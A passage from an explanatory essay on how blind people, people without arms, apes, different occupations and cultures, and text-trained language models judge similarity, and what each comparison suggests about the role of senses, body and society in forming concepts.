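| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The groups disagreed most about colour, the easiest feature to describe. They disagreed least about shape, although sighted people's descriptions of their shape piles were long and varied. The difference for shape (0.60 versus 0.46) was not statistically significant.

Blind people's mistakes also suggest that they infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. In an odd-one-out task about shape, 65 per cent of sighted people picked the parrot from a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, since the other two have long necks and long legs. But 63 per cent of blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. With a wolf, a gorilla and a bear, most sighted people picked the wolf and most blind people picked the gorilla. Half the blind participants thought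 that hippos have fur, a good guess for most land mammals. They did better than sighted people on sharks, which have scales too fine to see easily. Over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while three-quarters of sighted people said skin.

The result for colour is weaker evidence against learning from descriptions, because a feature that is easy to describe may not come up often. Sighted people can call an elephant grey in one word, but seldom need to, since most listeners already know. Kim and colleagues accept that people may talk less about animal colours, though they knew of no evidence for this. They also could not rule out an older explanation from the philosopher John Locke, who argued that a blind person can use a description of a shape because they have felt shapes, but can't connect a description of a colour with anything they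 have experienced.

Blind people may understand how colour works even when they don't know the colour of a particular object. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later experiment by Kim and others with 20 blind and 19 sighted people. *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (Neuroscience News) reports that the blind participants did not always agree that bananas are yellow, but they judged how likely two bananas are to be the same colour just as sighted participants did. Their explanations of why objects have the colours they do were equally detailed. This kind of knowledge helps people generalise, because they can use it to predict which properties of one banana the next will share.

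Blind participants knew a lot about the animals. The two groups' average rankings put the animals in nearly the same order of size. Individual blind participants' rankings matched an online group's less closely, scoring about 50 per cent on the measure used, compared with 81 per cent for sighted participants. Both groups placed elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently placed bears above cows, which can't be worked out just from knowing roughly what kind of animal a bear is.

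### Knowing a colour without using it

Kim and colleagues told people which feature to sort by. In everyday similarity judgements, people choose the features themselves, so they may know about a feature but give it little weight. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, by Speed, Poort and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues on fruit and vegetables. Most blind people could name the colours accurately, but they did not use colour to sort the items into groups, whereas sighted people did.

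This supports the idea that experience affects how much weight people give to different properties, even when they know the same facts. But the effect seems limited. Kim and colleagues report that, in this earlier work, blind and sighted people's judgements of common objects still correlated above 0.88.

More recent evidence also suggests that blind and sighted people disagree mainly about living things. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, asked blind and sighted adults in a brain scanner to judge how similar pairs of words were, without telling them which features to consider. The analysis of the judgements covered 19 people in each group. The two groups' ratings shared 87 per cent of their variation for verbs for mouth actions, such as "bite", but only 47 per cent for mammals and 37 per cent for birds.

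The blind participants agreed with each other less about how to group birds than the sighted participants did, with an average correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.44. They did not share an alternative way of grouping them. Without sight, people seem to have less to lead them to the same answer. The figure for blind participants may be too high, because Hauptman and colleagues excluded one blind person whose judgements were very different from the rest of the group's.

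A recent study of gestures, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, fits this pattern. When participants had to express words silently with their hands, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or awkward to handle, but about as often for things people do handle. To express "banana", people in both groups might start by pretending to peel one, but sighted people were more likely to go on and draw its outline in the air.

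Blindness is an imperfect test of what happens when one sense is removed. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people blind from birth, the part of the brain that normally processes vision also responds to language. They may therefore learn more from conversation than a sighted person would if denied the same visual information. They can also draw on their other senses. A blind person who learns that a blaze is brighter than a glow already knows from sound and heat what it means for one thing to be more intense than another.

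### Missing arms and left hands

Dreyfus's argument depended more on hands than on eyes. According to some theories, people understand an action by unconsciously rehearsing it in the part of the brain that controls their own movements. If so, someone who has never had hands should find it harder to understand what other people do with theirs. In 2016 the psychologists Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. These participants generally perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm and hand movements as efficiently as other people, despite some variation.

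The experiments were about actions, not about which objects the participants found alike. They weaken the argument that a person must have gripped things to understand gripping, but they don't show whether people without hands give grip less weight when they compare a cup with a ball. The fruit and vegetable experiment suggests that they might, even if they know how others hold both objects.

Handedness seems to affect some judgements. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Casasanto reported that right-handers tend to associate good things with the right and left-handers with the left. He called this idea the body-specificity hypothesis. When people had to put a good animal and a bad animal in boxes on either side of a cartoon figure, right-handers tended to put the good one on the right, and left-handers did the opposite. Casasanto and Tania Henetz later found the same pattern when children placed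 toys they liked and disliked.

This is hard to explain by language alone. English links the right side with good things, as in "right-hand man", and left-handers hear such phrases as often as anyone else. If they still prefer the left, their own bodies must be counteracting the influence of language. But left-handers could differ from right-handers in where they prefer to put good things and still agree with them about what counts as a chair.

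Everyone in these studies of blindness, limbs and handedness had a human brain, needs such as hunger, and a lifetime of contact with other people. Like Madeleine, they can show that someone may do without a particular sense or limb while keeping the rest, but not what would happen to a learner with no body at all.

### Does it matter whether people can pick things up?

Researchers can also look for the body's influence by changing what people can do while they judge similarity. In *The Treachery of Images*, Wilford, Raja and colleagues (2022) gave 48 students nine familiar things to compare: an apple, a roll of tape, a glove, a hammer, a lollipop, a pinecone, a ruler, a seashell and a spoon. A third arranged the real objects on a table, a third life-size pictures of them, and a third cards with their names. They saw three items at a time, in all 84 possible combinations, and put more similar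 items closer together.

The results for pictures and names correlated at 0.95. Those for real objects correlated less well with pictures (0.90) and with names (0.88). To check whether chance could explain this, Wilford and colleagues shuffled the students between the three groups 10,000 times. Only about 1 per cent of the shuffled correlations were below 0.90, and 0.02 per cent were below 0.88, while 39 per cent were below 0.95. So the students probably treated the real objects differently, though the high correlations mean most judgements were the same across the groups.

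Affordances might explain the difference, since a person can eat a real apple but not a picture of one. Students who had the real objects grouped the spoon with the apple and the lollipop, perhaps because all three have to do with eating. They also grouped the glove with the ruler and the hammer, which people use with their hands. Students who had pictures grouped the spoon only with the lollipop, which has a similar outline, and put the apple with the pinecone and the seashell, which are also roundish.

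Wilford and colleagues present this as one possible reading. A hammer and a ruler are both things to hold, but they are also both tools and both long, and they ended up together in all three conditions. The pictures and names also came on the same large cards, while the objects had no cards, and this alone could have made the first two sets of arrangements more alike. Wilford and colleagues suggest a follow-up that would be a better test, comparing hungry people with people who have just eaten. If hunger brought the apple closer to the spoon, the result would be hard to explain by shape or the cards, and it is what Dreyfus would have predicted.

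Most large collections of human similarity judgements, including THINGS, use photographs. If handling real objects changes how people group them, a model could match people's judgements of photographs and still miss part of what their bodies contribute to judging similarity.

### Chimpanzees and gorillas

Other apes have hands, needs and a social life, but no human language. In *Similarity and structured representation in human and nonhuman apes*, Hodgetts, Close and Hahn tested whether chimpanzees and gorillas judge similarity by separate features alone or, like humans, also by how the features fit together. To humans, two people who both wear a red hat and a blue shirt look more alike than they would if one wore a blue hat and a red shirt. The colours and clothes are the same in both cases, so counting shared features can't explain the difference.

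The test used pairs of coloured shapes. Suppose an ape sees a blue square beside a red circle, and then the same two shapes with their colours exchanged. Both pairs contain blue, red, a square and a circle, so a simple count of features is the same for both. Adding combined features such as "blue square" distinguishes these pairs, but the count is still the same when the two shapes only change places. Adding positions fixes that, but then some pairs that share fewer whole shapes with the original are rated as more similar to it than the pair that only changed places. Hodgetts and colleagues chose seven comparisons so that no such addition would make the count work for all of them.

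Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas were all sensitive to how the features fitted together, particularly when the shapes combined colour and form. So at least this part of how humans judge similarity doesn't depend on learning a human language. The result fits Quine's suggestion that animals begin with an innate sense of similarity, though these apes could also have learned it from experience.

The comparison can't separate the effects of the body from those of the brain, because humans share much of both with chimpanzees and gorillas. It also used shapes that have no use to an ape, such as a blue square, so the results can't show whether an ape would group a tree stump with a chair because it can sit on both.

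## Do people from different societies and occupations judge similarity differently?

Botanists and landscape gardeners have similar bodies but work with trees for different purposes. If they sort trees differently, the reason is probably what they know and do rather than any physical difference. Comparisons between occupations and societies therefore serve as natural experiments on how social life affects similarity judgments, though imperfect ones, because people are not randomly assigned to careers or countries.

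### Sorting trees for a living

In 1997 Medin and his colleagues compared taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance workers, all of whom knew trees well. Each person sorted the names of 48 trees into groups that went together. The taxonomists mostly followed scientific classification. The maintenance workers also grouped trees by their physical form, although they gave different weights to particular features. The landscapers departed furthest from scientific classification because they sorted trees by use, such as lining a street or decorating a garden.

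The researchers then asked about hidden biological properties, such as which other trees would probably share a disease found in one species. The taxonomists and maintenance workers based their answers on the groups they had made, but the landscapers relied instead on botanical kinship, especially whether trees belonged to the same genus. A landscaper might group a Norway maple with a honey locust because both survive beside a road, but still expect other maples to share the Norway maple's diseases.

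The landscapers therefore had at least two ways of grouping trees and used the one that suited the question. This fits Dreyfus's claim that purposes guide what people find alike, but these purposes came from a job rather than a bodily need. Landscapers learn what makes a good street tree from clients, colleagues and experience.

Purposes and ideals may also affect which members of a category seem most typical. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees by how good an example of a tree each was. The experts favoured tall trees. Closeness to the average did not explain either group's ratings, although many theories predict that average trees are the best examples because they are most like all the others.

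### Maya farmers and Michigan students

Also in 1997, Alejandro López and his colleagues compared students in Michigan with Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of northern Guatemala. Each group sorted the mammals of its own region. Because the two regions have different mammals, the researchers compared each group's sorting with the scientific classification. Both sortings resembled it closely, though few of the Itza' had studied biology.

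Later work with Maya groups, Menominee Native Americans and other people in the United States gave similar results for birds, reptiles, fish and trees. The average correlation between people's groupings and scientific classification was about 0.75 for everyday kinds such as oak or robin, and about 0.5 when the comparison included broader groups. Unlike scientists, for example, the Itza' put bats with birds, which makes sense if animals are grouped by how they move.

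Atran, Medin and Ross report in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* that all societies seem to classify plants and animals in similar ways. People also seem to generalise most readily at the same level of classification. Atran, Estin and colleagues found that both Michigan students and the Itza' treated kinds such as oak as special when inferring that members of a group would share a property. Students who knew little about oaks still expected oaks to have more in common with one another than trees in general do.

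The groups differed more when they reasoned about diseases. López and his colleagues described two pairs of mammals, each with a different disease, and asked which disease was more likely to affect all mammals. Michigan students usually chose the disease of the less similar pair, since a disease that affects two very different animals probably affects many others. The Itza' showed no such preference and often chose the disease of the more similar pair.

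When Julia Proffitt, Coley and Medin put the same sort of question to American tree experts in 2000, the experts, like the Maya, didn't favour the less similar pair of trees. They thought about how a disease might spread and where the trees grew. The difference may therefore not be between Maya and American ways of thinking. A student who knows little about trees must rely mainly on how similar they are, whereas an expert knows other reasons why two trees might catch the same disease.

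In a study published in 2002, Jeremy Bailenson and his colleagues found the same pattern when they asked Itza' Maya, American bird experts and American students to sort birds from North and Central America. All three sorted the birds in broadly similar ways, but the American experts' groupings were closer to those of the Itza' than to those of the American students. Knowledge of birds had led the experts and the Itza' to sort them more alike despite their very different cultures.

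Culture can still matter among people with equal expertise. Medin and his colleagues found that Menominee fishers in Wisconsin were more likely than other local experts to group fish by habitat. The Menominee fishers also mentioned more ways fish help each other when asked to answer quickly, but this difference disappeared when both groups had more time. The other fishers evidently knew about these relations too, but thought of them less readily.

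People are especially likely to agree about which plants and animals are similar, because common descent has produced clusters of similar species. Such agreement can't show whether people inherit a sense of what belongs together or learn it from these clusters, and people may not agree about household objects or social roles.

### Does a cow go with grass or with a chicken?

A person can group a cow with a chicken because both are animals, or with grass because cows eat it. Psychologists call the first grouping taxonomic, or categorical, and the second thematic, or relational. In 1972 Lian-Hwang Chiu reported that Chinese children chose relational groups more often than American children did. Richard Nisbett and others later connected this finding to a broader theory that East Asians pay more attention to context and relationships, while Westerners pay more attention to separate objects and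 their properties.

Researchers usually test each group in its own language, which makes it hard to tell the effects of culture from those of language. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, separated the two by testing bilingual people. They recruited 119 Chinese students in Beijing, and 131 Chinese and 43 European American students at the University of Michigan. Everyone saw sets of three words, such as "monkey", "panda" and "bananas", and chose the two most closely related. The Chinese students did this in either Chinese or English, assigned at random.

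The European Americans clearly preferred categories. Chinese students tested in English at the same American university did not, so the language of the test could not explain the whole difference, though it explained part of it for some of these students. The table gives the average number of relational choices minus categorical choices across ten sets, so a positive score means a preference for relations.

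| Chinese students | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| From the mainland, tested in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| From the mainland, tested in the US | 4.64 | −0.73 |
| From Hong Kong, tested in the US | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| From Singapore, tested in the US | 1.38 | −0.38 |

Mainland students moved towards the American pattern when they used English, particularly if they were living in America. Ji and colleagues found no reliable effect of language among students from Hong Kong and Singapore. The researchers suggest that people who learn English in early childhood connect both languages to one set of ideas, while those who learn it later at school connect English to a different set. If the structure of English made people think in categories, it should have affected all the groups.

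The Singapore result is weak by itself because it comes from only 21 students, and their average changed slightly more between languages than the Beijing average did. The evidence from Hong Kong is better, because a follow-up tested 59 students there and 57 in Beijing in both languages, about two weeks apart. The Beijing students again chose relations more often in Chinese, while the Hong Kong students showed no effect of language. The follow-up also corrected a fault in the original sets, which had offered more ways to choose a relation than a category, but it included no Americans.

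### What has held up?

*Re-examining cross-cultural similarity judgments using language statistics* (Le, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also found a difference between China and the United States, but a modest one. The study analysed the answers of 149 people in China, 110 in Vietnam and 119 in the United States to 105 sets of three words. On average, Chinese participants chose the relational match 65 per cent of the time, Vietnamese participants 60 per cent and Americans 56 per cent. Only the difference between China and the United States was statistically significant.

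The Americans also chose relations more often than categories, unlike the students in Michigan. Individuals within each country varied a lot. If each country's scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would favour relations more than a randomly chosen American only about two-thirds of the time.

Le and colleagues also tested whether the difference could come from people's experiences rather than from how they judge similarity. A Chinese person, for example, may have heard cows and grass mentioned together more often. The researchers used embeddings based on which words appear near each other in a large collection of text. They predicted that more people would choose grass if "cow" was closer to "grass" than to "chicken".

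English text predicted the Americans' choices best, and Mandarin text predicted the Chinese choices best, but Vietnamese text was not the best predictor of Vietnamese choices. For each country, adding text in the other two languages improved the predictions. The text also helped predict answers that had nothing to do with categories and relations, such as whether "yesterday" or "tomorrow" is more closely related to "today", and a general Chinese preference for relations can't explain those. But the direction of cause is unclear, because people who notice relations may also write about them more.

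Differences also appear within a single country. In *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues tested 44 people from northern Italy, 44 from the south and 70 Americans. Southern Italians chose relations more often than northerners, as an earlier study of Italian schools had found, and Italians chose them more often than Americans. Yet people in each country largely agreed about which sets to match by relation and which by category, and few people chose only relations or only categories.

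The format of the test may matter too. The Italians chose categories somewhat more often when they read words than when they saw pictures, though this result was borderline, and the Americans showed no clear effect. If adults read words and children look at pictures, a difference caused by format could therefore look like an effect of age.

Grammar seems to have little influence on how people judge similarity. Chinese speakers put a classifier between a number and a noun, and they use the same classifier, *tiáo*, for fish, rivers and trousers. In *Scope of linguistic influence*, Saalbach and Imai tested whether sharing a classifier makes things seem more alike, and whether Chinese speakers rely on relations while German speakers rely on categories. They found some support for both ideas in some tasks, but these effects were tiny compared with the influence of categories and relations on both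 groups.

The broader theory about East Asian and Western thinking has a mixed record. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive diversity in context*, recruited 240 children aged 3 to 12 in the United States and China. In one task, pairs of blocks made a machine play music, and the children had to decide whether it played because of the particular blocks or because the two blocks were different. Chinese children chose the relation 41 per cent of the time and American children 38 per cent. The difference was not reliable, although an earlier study had found a reliable one among three-year-olds.

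Results for adults have also been uneven, though findings from the cow question have held up better than much of the theory built around them. An earlier project, *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, found robust differences in the predicted direction in only five tasks. *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication*, which tested university students, also found few of the expected differences.

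### Different judgements or different questions?

Ji's and Le's participants had to say which things were most closely *related*, which is not quite the same as most alike. Someone could pair a monkey with bananas because monkeys eat them, and still agree that a monkey is more like a panda. Part of the cultural difference may therefore come from how people interpret an open question.

People can judge similarity in more than one way. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an odd-one-out task with 190 objects. Depending on their instructions, participants judged the objects by how they looked, what they were for, or which ones they would find together. Without such instructions, people have to choose a basis for comparison themselves, and their work or upbringing may affect that choice.

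The same person may also choose differently in different situations, as the mainland students did when they changed language. Wang et al. (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, argue that some cultural differences depend on the situation, which can bring out one of several cultural habits a person already has.

This makes the differences look shallower, but they still matter. Collins would say that knowing what somebody means by a question is a large part of belonging to a society. A person who always had to ask "alike in what way?" would find conversation difficult.

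### How talking brings categories together

Experiments that give people unfamiliar things to talk about can show how members of a society come to agree, which comparisons between societies can't. Markman and Makin (1998), in *Referential Communication and Category Acquisition*, had people make clear to a partner which items they meant, and found that communicating made different people's categories more alike.

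It also drew their attention to what the items had in common and to differences related to those shared features. With toy bricks, for example, someone might ask for "the one like the long blue brick, but shorter". This works only if both people compare the bricks by length. A private way of grouping the bricks doesn't help if the partner can't follow it, so people have a reason to use distinctions that others also notice.

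Talking might make two partners' categories more alike but different communities' categories less alike, since each community could settle on its own arbitrary system. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, tested this with an online "Grouping Game" in which players named ambiguous shapes that varied gradually, with no obvious boundaries between them. Big Think reported that 1,480 people took part. Some played alone, and others played in groups of up to 50.

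People who played alone or in small groups produced very different systems of categories, but large groups that had no contact with each other developed very similar ones. This is surprising because a larger group contains more people with their own ideas about what a shape looks like.

Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the result to critical mass. Once enough people in a group use a name, others adopt it because their partners will probably understand it. Suppose one person in ten thinks a shape looks like a crab, and no other description occurs to more than one person in fifty. In 81 per cent of pairs, neither person will think of a crab, so most pairs will settle on something else. But in a group of 50, about five people will say "crab" and no more than about one will say any other given name. In almost every large group, "crab" will therefore start with the most users and be more likely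 than other names to reach critical mass.

Big Think presented the study as evidence against the idea that categories are innate. The study does show that people can reach the same categories without each starting with them. But the groups still needed some shared starting point to reach the same categories as one another. If every name had been equally likely to occur to people, each large group could have agreed on a name, but different groups would have had no reason to agree on the same one. The players also had similar eyes, and because they came from one online labour market, they probably shared much of their language and culture.

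Wittgenstein thought that communication requires agreement in judgements, and these experiments suggest that communication can also increase people's agreement. Whether artificial agents would converge in the same way depends on what they share at the start.

### Does society create similarities or choose among them?

Most differences between groups look like choices among similarities that other people could also recognise. A taxonomist can understand why a landscaper puts two street trees together, and an American who puts the cow with the chicken knows that cows eat grass. In Tversky's terms, social life changes how much weight people give to features much more often than it lets them notice features that nobody else could.

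Sometimes, though, the resemblance itself depends on a society. A policeman and a postman are alike because both wear a uniform and work for the public, and neither job would exist without institutions. Outsiders can come to see such similarities, but only by learning about the practices behind them.

Expertise is a further complication, because people can choose only among similarities they know about. A student who can't tell a spruce from a fir can't consider a distinction that a forester thinks is important. Tests that use familiar objects tend to hide these differences in knowledge, since nearly everyone knows enough about cups and cats.

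"Human similarity judgements" are therefore an average over groups that differ. The groups' judgements of familiar objects and common animals overlap so much that the average is a useful guide to most people, but on more open questions it may describe nobody. Suppose that 80 per cent of one group put the cow with the chicken, while 80 per cent of an equally large group put it with the grass. The combined answers are split evenly, so the human ceiling for a model that gives one fixed answer appears to be 50 per cent, although it is 80 per cent within each group.

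Real differences between countries are usually much smaller than this. But a model can still match one country or occupation better than another, so it matters whose judgements it matches. A model that put the maple with the honey locust would score lower against most people's answers, though many landscapers would have made the same choice.

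## How closely do models trained on text match human similarity judgements?

A language model trained only on text has never seen, touched or moved anything, but people who have done so wrote that text. If the model groups things as people do, then judging similarity as humans do doesn't require having senses or a body. If its judgements differ from people's mainly for things that people see and handle, then text probably leaves out something about those experiences.

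Text-only models are useful as controls because they help isolate what language contributes, but they don't represent the leading AI systems of 2026, which also take in images and use software tools. Most of the models in these experiments are several generations old, so newer ones may not share their failures.

### Colours, notes and flavours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how alike pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had been trained on text alone, and GPT-4 on images as well. The researchers described each stimulus in writing, giving colours as the hex codes used in web design, such as #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt also included three pairs with human ratings as examples of how to answer. The researchers averaged ten answers for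 each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

The table gives the correlations they highlight. Loudness, the sixth kind of judgement, was also among the best.

| Judgement | Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.89 | Not measured |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
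| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | Not measured |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | Not measured |

Marjieh and colleagues could measure agreement between people only for pitch and consonants, because they had collected those ratings themselves. They split the participants into two halves and correlated the halves' answers. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than these correlations, but it was compared with the whole group's average, which is more reliable than the average of half the group. Its higher scores therefore don't show that it matches human judgements better than people match each other's. The comparison does show that 0.57 is a good score for consonants. There is no similar benchmark for timbre, so it is unclear whether 0.42 is good or bad.

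The models also reproduced some well-known patterns. They rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do, and GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the range of visible wavelengths, but people find them fairly similar because of how human vision works. A model could not get the wheel from wavelengths alone, so human vision must have influenced GPT-4's answers somehow.

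That influence could have come through ordinary talk about colour, as it apparently did for the blind students who learned the order of the colours. But it could also have come from the hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light to mix for a human eye. One purple, #A020F0, contains a good deal of red, so a model could infer that purple is partly like red by comparing the codes. The colour result is therefore weaker evidence about everyday language than it first appears.

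### Odd ones out in words

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test with familiar objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision the odd-one-out task, using the 1,854 objects in THINGS. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini received photographs. The researchers collected about 4.7 million choices from each model, to match the size of the human dataset, and fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each set.

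The embedding fitted to GPT-3.5's choices predicted 56.7 per cent of its other choices. The figure was 63.4 per cent for Gemini and 64.1 per cent for people. These figures measure how predictable each judge is, not how closely the models agree with people. A model that always grouped lizards with plants could be perfectly predictable and still disagree with people.

Du and colleagues compared two other models with people more directly, using 48 objects. The similarities implied by the models' choices correlated with the human ones at 0.51 for Llama 3.1, a language model, and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which also processes images. Xinhua (2025) reported that models whose training included images also matched human choices better in the study's wider comparison. The embedding fitted to human choices reached 0.90 on 48 objects, well above both models.

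People and models shared many dimensions, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport. But only people had separate dimensions for white, red, black and tube-shaped things. The models instead had some narrower ones, such as headwear and frozen treats. GPT-3.5 was not given the photographs, which might explain why it lacked the colour dimensions. But Gemini was given them and still lacked all four dimensions, so missing visual information can't be the whole explanation.

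Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave a text-only model, LLaMA3-70B, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. They used the numbers the model computed from each description as its embedding of the thing described. Instead of asking the model to make odd-one-out choices, they used these embeddings to predict the choices people made. The predictions were right 52.4 per cent of the time, a little over halfway between chance (33 per cent) and the ceiling (about 67 per cent).

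FastText, an older set of embeddings also learned from text, predicted 43.5 per cent, which is less than a third of the distance. The newer model also learned only from text, so a failure by one text model doesn't show that text lacks the necessary information. Some of the remaining gap may come from the test itself, because participants saw particular photographs while LLaMA3-70B received general descriptions.

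The method of measuring similarity matters too, because a model may not have a single set of similarity judgements. Du and colleagues compared models' choices with the distances between their embeddings and found a correlation of only 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared several ways of measuring similarity among 30 items, including choices between words and lists of features. The different methods gave consistent results for people but not for the language models of the time.

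### Senses and actions

Most people can tell a cat from a candlestick without thinking about how either feels to touch. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for the body's influence more directly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using two large collections of word ratings, which psychologists call norms.

The Glasgow norms contain ratings of 5,553 English words by 829 people. Xu, Peng and colleagues used seven properties from them: how pleasant, exciting, controllable, large, masculine or feminine, concrete and easy to imagine the thing is. They called these properties non-sensorimotor because the questions don't mention a particular sense or movement. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body. They also rated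 how much they use five parts of the body: the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. Both collections include the same 4,442 words.

The models received almost the same instructions as the people. When asked about their own experience, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how "human beings" experience each thing instead. They ran each model four times. For every property, they compared the model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with each other.

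The table shows how many properties each model passed, meaning that its agreement with people was not credibly lower than people's agreement among themselves.

| Model | Learned from images? | Non-sensorimotor (out of 7) | Senses (out of 6) | Actions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

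The two text-only models failed all 22 of their comparisons for senses and actions. A model can pass without matching people, because a test can miss a real difference. Such misses were most likely for senses and actions, where the researchers could compare only 105 and 196 pairs of people, against 22,730 pairs for the other properties. The models still failed more often on senses and actions, which makes the contrast more convincing.

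Even where GPT-4 failed, its ratings partly matched people's. When the researchers averaged the ratings before comparing them, the correlation was 0.66 for hands and arms, and 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness.

These results concern one property at a time, but similarity usually depends on several. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people find pasta more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. Xu, Peng and colleagues treated each word's ratings as a list of numbers, calculated the distances between words, and used RSA to compare the models with individual people. Only OpenAI's models matched people clearly less well on actions than on senses. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, agreement was about 0.02 lower for senses than for non-sensorimotor properties, and about 0.21 lower for actions. For PaLM and Gemini, it was more than 0.2 lower for both.

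This method weights every sense and body part equally, which people may not do when they compare things. A model that is poor at rating actions could therefore still be good at everyday similarity judgements, if actions usually matter little in those judgements.

Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons why actions were so difficult for the models. People may write about movements less often than about sights and sounds, or knowledge of movement may depend more on making the movements oneself. A simple shortage of text is an unlikely explanation, since they note that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. But even that much text can leave out things everybody knows about movement, such as how to pick up a cup.

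Later work has found similar weaknesses. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found limited agreement between models and people across thirteen sets of word norms, especially for norms about the senses. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found that models rated the familiarity of metaphors well when they were about the mind but only moderately well when they were physical. The models also made larger errors on metaphors that people find easy to picture.

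### Did pictures help?

Every pass on senses and actions came from GPT-4, which had learned from images. To see whether the images had helped, Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how closely each of the 18 properties correlated with vision in the human ratings. Concreteness correlates with vision, for example, but taste hardly does. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was larger for the more visual properties, and how visual a property was explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

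This is what we would expect if images helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and much else. GPT-3.5 may also have had more room to improve on visual properties. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested both models and GPT-4o, which processes sound and video as well as images, on 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms. They estimated the human ceiling by repeatedly splitting the human ratings into two groups of ten and correlating the two.

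| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 on sight, so more kinds of sensory data did not always bring better ratings. GPT-4o tended to rate words too highly on several senses at once. For example, it rated "teatime" 4.4 out of 5 for taste and 3.8 for smell, while people rated it about 2.7 and 1.8. The larger models reached the human ceiling for taste and smell, but that ceiling was fairly low because people agreed less about these senses.

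The comparison can't show what images alone contribute, since both GPT-4 and GPT-4o process them. In Marjieh and colleagues' study, GPT-4's lead over the older models was 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for both pitch and taste. If images had given GPT-4 a particular advantage with colour, its lead should have been greatest there. Xu, Peng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that processes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4 on their norms. Image training may help, but a model can apparently reach GPT-4's level without it.

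### Is the information missing from text?

When a model gives poor ratings, its training text may have lacked the information, or the model may have failed to use it. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. They collected new ratings from 291 Mandarin speakers on the same eleven senses and parts of the body. They then tried to predict the ratings from simple embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in Chinese web pages and news.

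Chen and colleagues' formula multiplied each number in a word's list by a weight and added up the results. They chose the weights using nine-tenths of the 2,859 words for which they had embeddings, predicted the ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every word had a prediction. The correlation between the predictions and the human ratings averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. For "breakfast", the formula predicted a taste rating of 3.0, while people gave it 4.5. When they compared the distances between words using RSA, the correlation was 0.54.

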